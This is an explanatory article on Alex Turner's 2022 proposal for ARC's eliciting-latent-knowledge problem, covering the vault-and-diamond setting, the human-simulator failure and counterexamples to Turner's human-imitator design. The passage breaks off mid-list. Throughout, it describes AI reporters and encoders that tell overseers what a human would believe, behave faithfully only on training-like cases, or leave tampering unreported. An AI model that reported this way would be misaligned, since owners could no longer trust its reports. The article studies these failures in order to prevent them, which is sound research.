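# Alex Turner's ELK proposal: thinking via a human imitator

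## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the rules of the prize

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to honestly answer questions when it knows the answers but humans cannot check them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a year-old research group made up of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, described the problem in December 2021 and a few weeks later offered cash prizes for ideas about solving it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, published one such idea in *ELK Proposal* (2022), which describes an AI that does part of its predictive thinking inside a frozen model of a human mind. Turner took the setting and the standard of success from ARC.

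### A vault, a camera and a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the setting of a diamond in a building full of sensors, traps and robotic machinery. The diamond's owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI to run it. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the start of a camera video and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the rest of the video. Humans say which outcomes they like in the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through possible action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

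A search like this finds plans that look good on camera. Some are simple enough for the owner to follow, such as opening a trapdoor under an intruder. Others are long combinations of movements that nobody can follow. One of these might let a thief put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steal the real one. The predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so the plan would score as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

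ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several versions of the obvious remedy, which is to add more cameras. In one version, an AI predicts what sensors would show if they were installed in places that have none. But if the AI running the vault finds and tampers with every sensor in the building, it would have tampered with these too, so an accurate prediction would show a faked reading. Christiano and Xu also disliked that this remedy leads owners to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

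ELK starts from the more hopeful observation that if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the screen goes up (including, say, a tear that appears in the screen an hour later), its calculations must somehow track the screen. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knowing", but give informal tests. The main one is that some feature of the predictor's computation correlates reliably with the fact in question, and that this correlation helps make the predictions accurate. An owner who could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" could reject the plan after a "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

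They ask only straightforward questions like this, about concrete things that a human understands. They don't address whether an atom-by-atom replica of a diamond counts as the same diamond.

### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is the component that answers questions. In ARC's simplest version, it is a second output attached to the predictor and reads the same internal calculation that produces the video.

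To train the reporter, humans need questions they can answer themselves. So they let a weak AI run the vault in ways simple enough that a person who sees the video and the actions can tell exactly what happened, and they label the results. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the reporter's parameters in small steps to reduce the training loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. They hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

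To see how this hope could fail, one has to say something about how the predictor works inside. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both it and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each node comes with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of its "parents", the nodes that point to it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

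P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the actions and the start of the video, and infers everything else, including the rest of the video. The human labeller sees the actions and the whole video, and infers what happened in the room.

The two nets need not contain the same nodes. An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between two such sets. The human might have one node for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which of the human's options covers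 that location. ARC worried more about messy mismatches, where there is no simple way to translate between the two ontologies. Its researchers gave the example of the large language models of the day, in which people could recognise some, but far from all, of the internal structure.

Two different reporters can do well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's inferred state into values for the human's nodes and answers from those. The human simulator ignores most of that state and uses only the start of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video. It runs the human's own inference on them and gives the answer a human viewer would give.

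The example of the thief with the screen shows how they compare. The first two rows below describe situations like those in training, and the third arises only later, once a stronger AI runs the vault.

| Situation | What the camera shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief falls through a trapdoor | The fall, then the diamond on its pedestal | On the pedestal | "Safe" | "Safe" |
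| The thief puts up the screen in plain view | The screen going up, then a picture of the diamond | In the thief's bag | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| The screen goes up without a visible trace | The diamond, apparently undisturbed | In the thief's bag | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

In the second row, the human sees the screen arrive and reaches the right conclusion, so a simulation of the human does too. Every training example is like this, because humans can only label what they understand. The two reporters therefore have the same loss. Scott Alexander, in his popular account *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, comments that an AI trained this way has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes, and might as well choose between them at random.

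Labelling errors make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them while training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. ARC mostly set such errors aside because it considered the problem hard enough with perfect labels. A human simulator also does more harm than giving occasional wrong answers. Once the search for plans relies on its reports, undetectable tampering scores as well as real protection, and the owner still can't tell them apart.

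### One possible world is enough

ARC tests training strategies on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, with as much detail as necessary about how the predictor and the humans reason. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. Unless the builder can show that the world is inconsistent or that training would not find the bad reporter, the strategy fails, no matter how improbable the world is.

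The breaker's counterexample must show the model giving an unambiguously wrong answer to a question it understands, even though it knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues also decline to consider silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training methods to weed those out. Which reporters count as silly is a matter of judgement, and that judgement matters for some of the objections to Turner's design.

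The researchers were this strict because they feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, since one can try out many ideas on simplified examples in the time it takes to run a single experiment. However, a counterexample doesn't show how likely a failure is, and ARC's post on counterexamples claimed only that the failures were possible. A strategy can therefore fail on a counterexample and still work on the systems that people actually build. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

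The report describes several rounds of the game, which help explain what the contest later asked for. In some rounds, the builder tries to improve the data. For instance, one human could operate the vault and try to fool a second human who is watching, then supply the labels, knowing what the trick was. This defeats a reporter that simulates the watcher, but not one that draws the best inferences possible with human concepts, because such a reporter sees through any trick a human could devise. A stronger AI might later use a trick outside those concepts, perhaps corrupting the camera's memory through a property of transistors unknown to humans, and this reporter would miss it.

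The builder can respond by giving the humans AI assistants that teach them more about the world. The breaker can reply that gradient descent may pick up knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling human science. In that case, the humans could not learn everything the predictor knows within ARC's limit, which allows only slightly more computation than training the AI without any safeguard.

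Other moves rely on regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss so that training minimises the sum of the two. In the textbook case that Google's *L2 regularization* describes, the penalty is for complexity. When two reporters have the same loss, the penalty alone decides between them, so the builder needs a penalty that is larger for the human simulator.

Penalizing complexity may not favor a translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a human's understanding, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that mapping grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, expressing "there are two people in here" in those terms may take more machinery than simulating a human. Penalizing computing time has much the same problem, but the case against it is less decisive. The translator might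 save computation by reusing inferences the predictor has already made, and Christiano and colleagues did not rule out a clever dataset that would turn this into a real advantage.

They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation to answer. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The breaker replies with a scenario in which a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only afterwards decides whether to steal it. What the human will believe is then settled before whether the diamond is stolen, so a reporter can avoid the penalty by saying what the human will believe.

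### The prize

The contest opened in January 2022. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, a board member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), urged people to enter and explained that the contest's main purpose was to find researchers ARC might hire. The terms fit that purpose because they rewarded partial progress. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to specify a training strategy that survived every counterexample described so far, but not to solve ELK.

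Any proposal that met this bar would earn $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered before and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Promising ideas that ARC already had could earn amounts in between. Entries had to arrive before 15 February 2022. Once ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to deal with it as well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 197 proposals came in.

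The rules list nine features of a hard case. A winning strategy had to handle all of them at once or show them to be impossible. Most of these features restate lessons from the report, for example that tampering may leave no trace a human would find suspicious, and that it may be impossible to expose afterwards.

The assumption on the list that matters most for Turner's proposal is about how much computation direct translation needs. The breaker can make the predictor's net as large as they like, and a single human concept can depend on a fixed fraction of all its nodes, so the computation needed for direct translation grows without limit, while the human's net does not grow with it. ARC also assumes that inference in the human's net is easy enough for the human simulator to match the direct translator on any question a human interrogator can think of. A strategy therefore cannot rely on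 honesty taking less computation, because with a large enough predictor, simulating the human takes less computation to get the same answers. ARC did leave a gap, since it could not rule out that the designer of a training method would find a trick for generating questions that are hard for the simulator.

The rules also give the breaker a general-purpose move called "get what you train for". For any loss the builder proposes, the breaker may imagine a model that chooses its outputs to minimize exactly that loss. The builder must then explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does. This is a demanding standard for schemes meant to produce honesty as a by-product of some other goal, such as good prediction. Even if honesty helps with that goal, the breaker may assume that the model has learned a dishonest method if one helps slightly more.

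The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also told entrants it suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. ARC would hold proposals that only penalised bad behaviour to a higher standard. It thought the most likely exception was a scheme that reliably made gaming the loss require too much computation, probably by using the AI itself to help compute the loss.

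## The design: an AI that does part of its thinking in a model of a human mind

In ARC's simplest set-up, the predictor doesn't need the reporter and predicts the video equally well whether or not the reporter is honest, so training it to predict well doesn't favour the direct translator. In *ELK Proposal*, posted on 22 February 2022, a week after the contest closed, Alex Turner wanted to make honest translation a means to good prediction. He hoped the AI would get the most out of its time in the human model by describing the situation in concepts that a human mind can work with.

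Turner described this as a way to "route a smart entity's performance through a dumb entity's understanding". People normally do interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a neural network mean, from the outside. In this design, the AI would interpret itself for a less capable mind because doing so would lower its prediction error.

### One pass through the system

Suppose the AI has n steps of thinking time before it must predict the rest of the video, and that a share p of those steps belongs to the human imitator, a frozen model of the person who labels the training data. A single run then goes as follows:

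1. The predictor takes in the start of the video and the planned actions, and thinks for n(1 − p)/2 steps.
2. The encoder writes the predictor's state into the human imitator, which runs the human's own inference for pn steps.
3. The decoder carries the imitator's conclusions back to the predictor, which thinks for another n(1 − p)/2 steps and outputs the rest of the video.
4. The encoder writes the predictor's final state into the human imitator, and the reporter reads the answer to the question from there.

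The thinking in the first three steps adds up to n. With n = 90, the time divides like this:

| Human share p | Predictor, before the hand-off | Human imitator | Predictor, after the hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 steps | 0 steps | 45 steps |
| 1/3 | 30 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |
| 1 | 0 steps | 90 steps | 0 steps |

The predictor does all the thinking at p = 0 and none at p = 1. With no thinking from the predictor, the encoder can pass on only the start of the video and the planned actions, and the system has to build its prediction from the human imitator's conclusions. The schedule allots no steps to the encoder or the decoder, although both do work, and the encoder may have a lot to do if the predictor's ontology differs greatly from the human one.

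To see what the middle stage is for, suppose a thief is walking towards the pedestal while the planned actions open a trapdoor. The predictor works out where the thief will be when the floor gives way. The encoder then sets the matching nodes in the human's Bayes net to show that a person is there with no floor under them. Human inference is good enough to conclude that the person falls. The decoder passes this conclusion back to the predictor, which can use its remaining steps to work out what the fall will look like on camera.

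The predictor keeps its own state while the human imitator runs, and the decoder adds the imitator's conclusions to that state rather than replacing it. In the comments on *ELK Proposal*, one reader worried that compressing a vast mind into a human-sized one would lose information and make the predictor worse. Another replied that the AI doesn't have to pass its whole state through the human model, which is there as extra computing power. The Alignment Research Center described the same structure when it reviewed the contest entries: the predictor reaches a state S, a translated version S′ goes to a system that reasons as a human would, and the predictor combines the result with S before continuing. This design differs from those with a true bottleneck, such as Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* (2022), where the predictor gets information about the world only through the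 reporter's answers.

The proposal depends on the last stage using the same encoder, with the same parameters, as the hand-off in the middle. By the last stage, the video prediction is finished, so an honest translation can no longer improve it. But if training has shaped the encoder to translate accurately in the middle of the run, where accuracy may improve the prediction, it should also translate accurately at the end, where the owner needs it.

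It also partly answers another question from the reader who worried about lost information, which was how an encoder differs from a reporter that reports on everything, and why it wouldn't go wrong in all the same ways. Most of the difficulty does move from the reporter to the encoder. But ARC's reporter only had to match human labels, while Turner's encoder also has to help with prediction, which gives training a second source of evidence about the encoder.

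### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Each training example contains the start of a video, the planned actions, the rest of the video, a question and the human's answer. The system receives the start of the video, the actions and the question, and must produce the rest of the video and the answer.

The human imitator stays frozen during training, so gradient descent never changes its parameters. Otherwise training could gradually turn it into an extension of the predictor, and its nodes would stop meaning what they mean to the human. The predictor, encoder, decoder and reporter all learn together, so errors in the answers also change the predictor, and errors in the predicted video also change the encoder. In ARC's baseline, by contrast, the reporter is added to a predictor that is already trained.

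With two things to get right, the designer has to decide how much each one counts. The simplest way would be a weighted sum:

total loss = video loss + λ × answer loss

If one network can be as good as possible at both tasks, the weight λ hardly matters. Otherwise, λ determines which task suffers. A small λ could lead to some wrong answers in exchange for a better video. A large λ could lead to a worse video, which would weaken the pressure meant to make the encoder honest. Turner left the balance open and noted that it might change the analysis.

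Humans label only what they understand, so the system gets no training in handing over situations the human can't understand. Those are the situations where the owner will most want an honest answer.

### The assumptions

Turner took from ARC the assumption that both the AI and the human reason with Bayes nets. Under this assumption, the encoder only has to set values for the human's nodes to write a state into a human mind. The assumption also gives a meaning to thinking for a number of steps. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that exact probabilities in a large net can be very hard to compute, so a realistic reasoner would approximate them, and many approximation methods get more accurate the longer they run.

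In a footnote, Turner suggested that the Bayes nets might not be essential, and that the proposal seems to need only two minds for which the amount of time spent thinking is a meaningful quantity. This weaker requirement still excludes a case that a reader raised, a neural network with a single hidden layer. Such a network maps its input to its output in one pass, so it has no intermediate point at which it could stop and consult another mind.

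The boldest assumption is that the designer has a perfect simulation of a human mind, specifically that of the person who labels the data. Nobody has anything like this. Turner called it a simplification that may not be realistic, and defended it by arguing that it doesn't make ELK obviously trivial. That seems right. A perfect copy of the labeller, shown the predicted video, would believe exactly what the labeller would, including that the diamond is safe when an invisible screen hides the theft. The copy provides human understanding, but it doesn't show which of the predictor's nodes correspond to which of the human's. Turner also expected that if the approach worked with a perfect copy, one could probably relax the requirement.

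It matters that the copy is of the labeller rather than of people in general, because the reporter learns from that one person's answers. It helps if the nodes the reporter reads are the same ones the labeller consulted.

### From a faithful encoder to an honest answer

Turner described what each trained part should ideally learn. The encoder should learn an extremely good, perhaps the best possible, mapping from the AI's ontology to the human's. The decoder should efficiently incorporate the human's conclusions into the predictor's state. The reporter should copy what Turner called the human's query function, which maps a person's state of mind to an answer.

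A query function takes a question, picks out the relevant nodes and computes an answer from their values. All the hard inference happens before the question is asked. For example, a person who has just watched the robber fail to take the diamond already has a mental picture of what happened. If asked whether the robber takes the diamond, they consult the part of that picture that concerns the diamond's fate and say no. If asked whether anyone opened the door, they consult a different part.

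If the encoder and the reporter both turn out as intended, the system gives honest answers. Suppose the predictor has concluded by its final step that the thief has the diamond. If ELK is solvable in this case, some direct translator could report the theft, so some mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones must exist. The faithful encoder applies that mapping and sets the human imitator's node for the diamond's location to "in the thief's bag". The reporter looks up that node and answers "stolen". Whether training would find this intended system is a separate question.

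Turner then argued that the reporter is the easy half, assuming training has already produced a faithful encoder. The training labels came from a real person who watched the whole video, inferred what happened in the room and looked up the answer. On those examples, the person basically understood the situation. A capable predictor will have inferred the rest of the video by the end of its run, so a faithful encoder will leave the human imitator in nearly the same state of mind as the labeller. In the trapdoor example, the labeller saw someone fall in and knows that the actions opened the trapdoor. The imitator will represent these facts too, perhaps with a few more details from the predictor. The reporter then only has to learn which nodes to look at.

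A reporter could also match the labels indirectly. It could recover the video and the actions from the human imitator's state, ignore everything else the encoder wrote there, and run its own simulation of a person watching. This reporter would be the human simulator again, one stage later. It would score just as well on the training examples, but when the screen goes up without a trace, it would answer "safe" even though the imitator's state in effect already contained the answer "stolen".

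Turner thought this reporter "rather ridiculous" and expected a penalty on complexity or computing time to rule it out. Such penalties failed in ARC's game because the direct translator there has to deal with the whole predictor, which can be arbitrarily large. Turner's reporter reads only a human mind of fixed size. Looking up a few nodes in that mind takes less machinery than simulating the mind again from scratch, however large the predictor grows. So the usual counterexample to these penalties doesn't apply to his reporter, and this is probably the most solid part of the proposal.

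The argument needs accurate labels. If the labeller makes a mistake that the predictor doesn't, a faithful encoder will give the imitator more accurate information than the person it copies had, and an honest lookup will then lower the reporter's score. Like ARC, Turner set labelling errors aside.

It also needs the faithful encoder to be learned before the reporter, but in training both parts start out untrained and learn at the same time. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that one would still have to show that the two can be learned together, or that the encoder can be learned first, and set the question aside.

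Turner worried least about the decoder. It affects how well the system predicts during training, but the final answer doesn't pass through it, so a poor decoder can't make the answer false if the encoder is faithful. The decoder still matters indirectly, because if it can't use the human imitator's conclusions, they don't help the predictor, and training puts little pressure on the encoder to be faithful. Turner expected that, given a faithful encoder, the pressure to predict well would produce a competent decoder.

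### Competitiveness

ARC wanted a solution that people would have no strong incentive to skip. Christiano and colleagues compare any proposal with the "unaligned benchmark", the system one would have built without trying to solve ELK. The modified system should stay within the limit on training computation, take about as long to run as the benchmark, and do its original job about as well when nobody asks it a question. Turner's design seems poorly suited to these requirements because it spends a large share of its thinking time in a model of a human mind.

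Turner answered that the damage during training is limited. Because the predictor keeps its own state, it can ignore whatever the decoder sends back, so it need never do worse than a predictor with (1 − p) times the original thinking time. With 90 steps and p = 1/3, it can do at least as well as a predictor with 60 steps. The guarantee weakens as p rises and disappears at p = 1. It also covers only the quality of the predictions, not the compute needed for training, which includes running the encoder, the decoder and a simulated human mind on every example.

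After training, the owner can set p to 0, so that the predictor uses all 90 steps. Turner thought this would usually be the best use of them, since a superhuman predictor presumably gets more out of each step than the encoder, human and decoder do together. After the last step, the encoder writes the final state into the human imitator, and the reporter answers questions about it. For this to work, training has to vary both p and when the hand-off happens, so that the predictor learns to work alone and the encoder learns to translate its state at any time.

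Turner acknowledged that training may lead the predictor to think in ways that are easier to translate into human concepts and back. This would help the encoder, but it could also keep the predictor from using methods that work better but are harder to translate. Setting p to 0 frees up the predictor's time but doesn't undo these habits, which are by then part of its parameters. Turner was unsure how much this would matter.

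## Would training favour honest translation? The argument and the counterexamples

Turner wrote that finding a way to learn a faithful encoder "would be a big deal". The case for expecting training to produce one rests on the claim in *ELK Proposal* that the intended system has a lower training loss than a naive human simulator.

### The loss argument

The naive simulator is an encoder that reads the start of the video, the actions and the predictor's forecast of the rest. It works out what a human viewer would believe and forces the human imitator to believe it. Like the human simulator in ARC's game, it leads to the right answer on every training question. The argument against it goes like this:

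1. The human imitator's steps improve the prediction only if the encoder gives the imitator useful information about the situation.
2. The naive simulator gives it only beliefs that follow from a forecast the predictor has already made. The predictor learns nothing from getting them back, so the share p of the thinking time goes to waste.
3. A faithful encoder gives the imitator something to reason from, and some of the conclusions help the predictor.
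4. Both encoders lead to correct answers in training, so the video loss decides between them, and it is lower for the faithful encoder.

A rough tally, which is an illustration and not part of Turner's post, shows what the size of this advantage depends on. Let e be the worth of one step of human inference, measured in predictor steps, when the encoder is faithful. Out of n steps, the naive simulator gets n(1 − p) useful ones and the faithful encoder gets n(1 − p) + pne. With n = 90 and p = 1/3, that is 60 against 60 + 30e. If e is 1/3, the numbers for different values of p are:

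| Human share p | Naive human simulator | Faithful encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 useful steps | 90 useful steps |
| 1/3 | 60 useful steps | 70 useful steps |
| 2/3 | 30 useful steps | 50 useful steps |
| 0.9 | 9 useful steps | 36 useful steps |

The advantage is pne, so it shrinks as e does, and e presumably keeps falling as predictors improve. If so, the pressure towards honesty is weakest for the best predictors, whose owners need it most. Turner raised a related worry about the other side of the ratio. Turner argued that if the scheme definitely breaks when the simulated human is two standard deviations below average in intelligence, it probably doesn't start to work robustly somewhere between that person and a smart one.

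Extra useful steps also don't help a predictor that already gets every pixel right without them. Turner noted this exception in a footnote. It could easily arise, because the training videos show only situations that people can follow. Turner's remedy was to make p close to 1 in some training runs, so that the human imitator has to do most of the computation. But the pressure to translate is then strongest when the predictor has had the least time to work out anything that needs translating. At p = 0.9, it has had at most 9 steps before the hand-off and may have worked out little that isn't obvious from its input.

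Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* makes a parallel argument about a predictor that has to rely on the reporter's answers. A human simulator would lose more of what the model knows than a direct translator, so the predictions would suffer. They add the condition that some training situations must require superhuman understanding to predict well. Their design can include such situations because it trains the reporter on human labels separately. Turner's design can't, because every training example comes with a human label.

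Even strong training pressure acts only on the encoding in the middle of the run, because honesty in the final encoding does not increase the predictive reward. So the owner depends on the encoder being unable to tell its two uses apart.

### Cheating only at the end

Suppose the predictor wipes its internal state at the last moment and keeps only its forecast of the video. Even a faithful encoder could then translate only what a human viewer could see, so the answer would be "safe" when the screen goes up without leaving a trace. Turner replied that this can't minimise the loss, because a system that spends all its time thinking predicts slightly better. That advantage might come from just one extra step out of 90, and there would be none if the last step no longer improves the forecast. A better reason to doubt this counterexample is that wiping the state gains nothing in training either,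 as long as the labels are accurate.

A more worrying encoder translates accurately in the middle of the run, but checks whether the predictor has finished and simulates a human if it has. This check is easy with a fixed schedule. At p = 1/3, for instance, the hand-off always comes after 30 of the predictor's steps and the question after 60. Turner proposed choosing both p and the time of the hand-off at random. The hand-off could then come near the end of the forecast, so the encoder can't conclude from a nearly complete forecast that the reporter is next. Turner wanted values of p near 0 and near 1 to come up reasonably often, as well as exactly 0 and exactly 1.

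The encoder could still infer when its next reader is the reporter, because each run has only one hand-off, after which the decoder adds the imitator's conclusions to the predictor's state. One commenter on the post suggested a schedule that would prevent this inference by switching to the human mind and back a random number of times at random intervals. The commenter was concerned with a different problem, that the predictor might reason in human concepts up to the hand-off and then return to its own once "the threat of translation is past", leaving the encoder useless for the final state. Turner answered that the randomised schedule was a similar modification. That schedule removes the predictable halfway point, but only repeated hand-offs would hide whether the last one has already happened.

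In the original schedule, the reporter reads the imitator's state after the hand-off but before the imitator runs. The encoder could also exploit this by simulating a human viewer and planting beliefs that give the right answer if the reporter reads them at once. If the imitator starts thinking instead, the planted beliefs turn into something that helps the predictor but never corresponds to what is happening in the vault. For example, the node for the diamond's location might start at "on the pedestal" and, a few steps later, hold an intermediate result in a calculation about shadows.

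Turner's fix was to have the imitator think during training, for a number of steps that varies between examples, before the reporter reads its state, so the right answer has to survive human inference. Turner thought this would probably eliminate a class of "fragile" encodings that stop making sense when a human reflects on them, and might push the encoder towards faithful ones. After training, the reporter can read the imitator's state immediately.

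All these changes to the schedule remove observable differences between encoding for thought and encoding for an answer. They work against an encoder that behaves differently in the two cases, but not against one that is unfaithful in the same way every time or one whose behaviour depends on the situation in the vault.

### Translating only what humans already understand

janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher, proposed an encoder of the latter sort. If a human could understand the situation without a translation, it translates accurately, and otherwise it doesn't. Every training example shows a situation that humans understand, so this encoder has exactly the same loss as a faithful one.

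Turner's reply is weaker here. An encoder like this essentially checks whether it is on the training distribution. Turner thought this was an implausible thing to learn, but allowed that it might count as plausible in ARC's game. The encoder meets the conditions Christiano and colleagues set for a counterexample, so Turner would have to rely on their exemption for silly reporters, like the one that outputs "banana".

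The comparison with "banana" is only partly fair, because translation could stop where human understanding stops for ordinary reasons. Another commenter pointed out that functions learned on simple cases often generalise badly to complex ones. An encoder could fail this way without checking anything. The commenter imagined a human mind that can only count to ten and an encoder with far more than that to convey. When the encoder starts feeding in larger numbers, the mind produces outputs it normally never would, and it becomes doubtful whether the mind still thinks like a human.

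Turner also listed the possibility that the predictor divides up the work and passes on only the parts that humans are good at. In the vault, it might pass on the thief's route and intentions but not information about a fault in the camera's memory that no human would understand. That could be the most efficient way to use both the predictor and the human imitator. But if the theft depends on the fault, the imitator may never get the information that the diamond is gone.

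One could try to close this gap by also training the system to predict videos that humans can't follow, without asking questions about them. An encoder that stopped translating in those cases would lose the imitator's help. However, this training would reward any encoding that makes the imitator useful, not only a faithful translation.

### Imaginary cameras

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the counterexample that Turner accepted as definite. Hubinger's encoder uses everything the predictor has inferred to work out what additional cameras would have shown. It then gives the human imitator this footage in what Turner described as a "telepathic vision".

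In the trapdoor example, the encoder might render views from the ceiling, from behind the pedestal and from the shaft below. From these, the imitator can infer that the thief is about to step onto an opening floor and will fall. That conclusion helps the predictor about as much as it would after a faithful translation. The answers are also correct, because a few well-placed cameras give an accurate picture of any situation that humans understand.

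Now suppose a stronger AI runs the vault and finds a plan that would fool any camera. The Alignment Research Center's post on counterexamples had described an extreme case, in which tiny machines take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. If someone broke an egg there, the machines could imitate the crack and make a yolk on demand. In the vault, the predictor has inferred that the diamond is gone, but the encoder accurately renders the extra views, and each shows a diamond on the pedestal. The human imitator concludes from these views that the diamond is there, so the reporter answers "safe".

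In this case the reporter looks up the right node in a human mind, as Turner intended, but the belief it finds there is false. So the argument that a faithful encoder makes the reporter easy to learn can be correct and still not help. The changes to the schedule don't help either, because this encoder does the same thing at every hand-off and its footage still makes sense after any number of steps of human thought.

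In ARC's version of the problem, people deliberately ask an AI for imaginary readings. In Hubinger's counterexample, training leads to the cameras without anyone asking for such readings. That seems easy to imagine, since training already teaches the predictor to produce camera footage.

In the tally, let c be the worth of a human step when the imitator reasons from imaginary footage. This encoder gets 60 + 30c useful steps. If c equals e, it ties with the faithful encoder and the loss doesn't favour either. If c is 0.34 and e is 1/3, it gets 70.2 steps to the faithful encoder's 70, so training favours the encoder that uses imaginary footage. People have a lifetime of practice in reasoning from what they see, so c could well be larger than e, and ARC's rules let the breaker assume that it is.

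### Other uses for a human mind

Leo Gao, another AI alignment researcher, pointed to the demands of the encoder's own work. Unlike Turner's reporter, the encoder has to deal with the whole predictor, so translating probably gets more demanding as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while simulating a human doesn't.

Gao's encoder therefore simulates a human, sets the nodes that matter for the question to the right answers, and spends most of its computation on predicting the video. It stores the results in the rest of the human imitator's nodes, where the decoder picks them up. Let T be the cost of translating and H the cost of simulating a human, both in predictor steps, and suppose both encoders have the same budget. Gao's encoder saves T − H steps and gives up the imitator's help, worth 30e, so it wins when

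T − H > 30e

With e = 1/3, a saving of more than 10 steps is enough. A higher p requires a larger saving, more than 27 steps at p = 0.9. But T has no obvious upper limit, while H stays fixed and e can't grow much if the predictor keeps getting better. However, the imitator's inference has to preserve the stored results, which may restrict how much the encoder can hide.

A commenter asked more generally why the best use of the human imitator would involve clearly explaining to it what the AI expects to happen. The AI could instead show it several video clips and find out which looks most realistic, without revealing anything about the diamond. The imitator would then improve the prediction without being told the situation, which contradicts the first step of the loss argument. Worse, gradient descent might use the frozen imitator as a "reservoir". In reservoir computing, a fixed network transforms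 the input, and training changes only the part that reads the result. The imitator could serve well as the fixed network, with the encoder choosing its inputs and the decoder learning to read its outputs. The Alignment Research Center later raised a similar objection when it reviewed the contest entries.

Turner conceded the point, replying, "I do think this is what happens given the current architecture." In the post, Turner had argued as a sanity check that the intended system would solve ELK, but not that it was the only system with the lowest loss. Turner had originally hoped that a human mind would predict best when given honest information, and that a preference for simple reporters would force some honesty, though Turner did not know how much. With further thought, Turner increasingly saw that there were other, perhaps better, ways to use the human mind, and the work became a search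 for a crisp counterexample.

The human imitator's mistakes are another reason training might favour an encoder that distorts. If the imitator always overestimates a thief's jump by the same amount, the decoder can correct for this and the encoder can stay faithful. If the errors are harder to undo, the encoder may do better by representing the trapdoor as wider than it is, so that the imitator reaches the right conclusion from a false premise. Turner suggested having the imitator do perfect inference instead, but this would make the approach less likely to carry over to human thinking that doesn't fit neatly into a Bayes net.

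The training questions provide some protection against encodings that have little to do with the vault. The system still has to answer correctly, and Turner thought that an unfaithful encoding would seem to require a reporter other than the intended one. Hubinger's cameras show that this isn't always true. When it is true, the unfaithful encoder and the unintended reporter could reinforce each other. With an unfaithful encoder, looking up the obvious nodes gives wrong answers, so training may push the reporter towards simulating a human despite a complexity penalty. Once the reporter does this, a more faithful encoder no longer improves the answers. Turner wondered whether training could get stuck there, in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. Training would need to reach a bad encoder first, but the encoder is already unfaithful when it starts out untrained.

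Turner remained excited about the proposal, which "seems to at least defeat the naive human simulator in an interesting way", but accepted that it fails in the worst case. A successful design would have to rule out every way of getting useful computation out of a human mind except direct translation, and Turner doubted that this was possible. He put the probability that every simple design has counterexamples at 90%.

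## How the prize's organisers judged the strategy, and what later work shows

In March 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the results of its contest. It gave out $274,000, as 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 top prize. Most of the 197 proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, and its researchers admitted they had underestimated how much the entrants' ideas would converge.

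ARC sorted the proposals into families by the counterexamples that broke them. One family, which ARC called "train the predictor to use the human model as a subroutine", has the same structure as Turner's proposal. A subroutine is a piece of a program that other pieces call to do a particular job.

It is unclear who deserves credit for this entry in the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) discussed the strategy under the heading for prizes, but its list of winners, which groups people by strategy, has no line for it. Turner is not on that list, nor among the winners in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covers 30 proposals from before 14 January. Turner published *ELK Proposal* a week after the deadline and thanked Mark Xu for feedback, but did not mention entering the contest. The lack of a prize would be weak evidence against the proposal, since ARC warned that not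 receiving one "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal".

### A computer in the corner

ARC's version of the strategy differs from Turner's in who does the human thinking. Turner used a copy of the labeller's mind, while the Alignment Research Center imagined an AI that performs inference in the human's model, possibly much better than any human could. ARC agreed with Turner that an honest translation could save the predictor some computation and that human simulation would not. Its objection was that a dishonest description might save more. In Turner's terms, the counterexample works like this:

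1. The predictor needs the result of some calculation C, for instance how the shadows in the vault will fall once the trapdoor opens.
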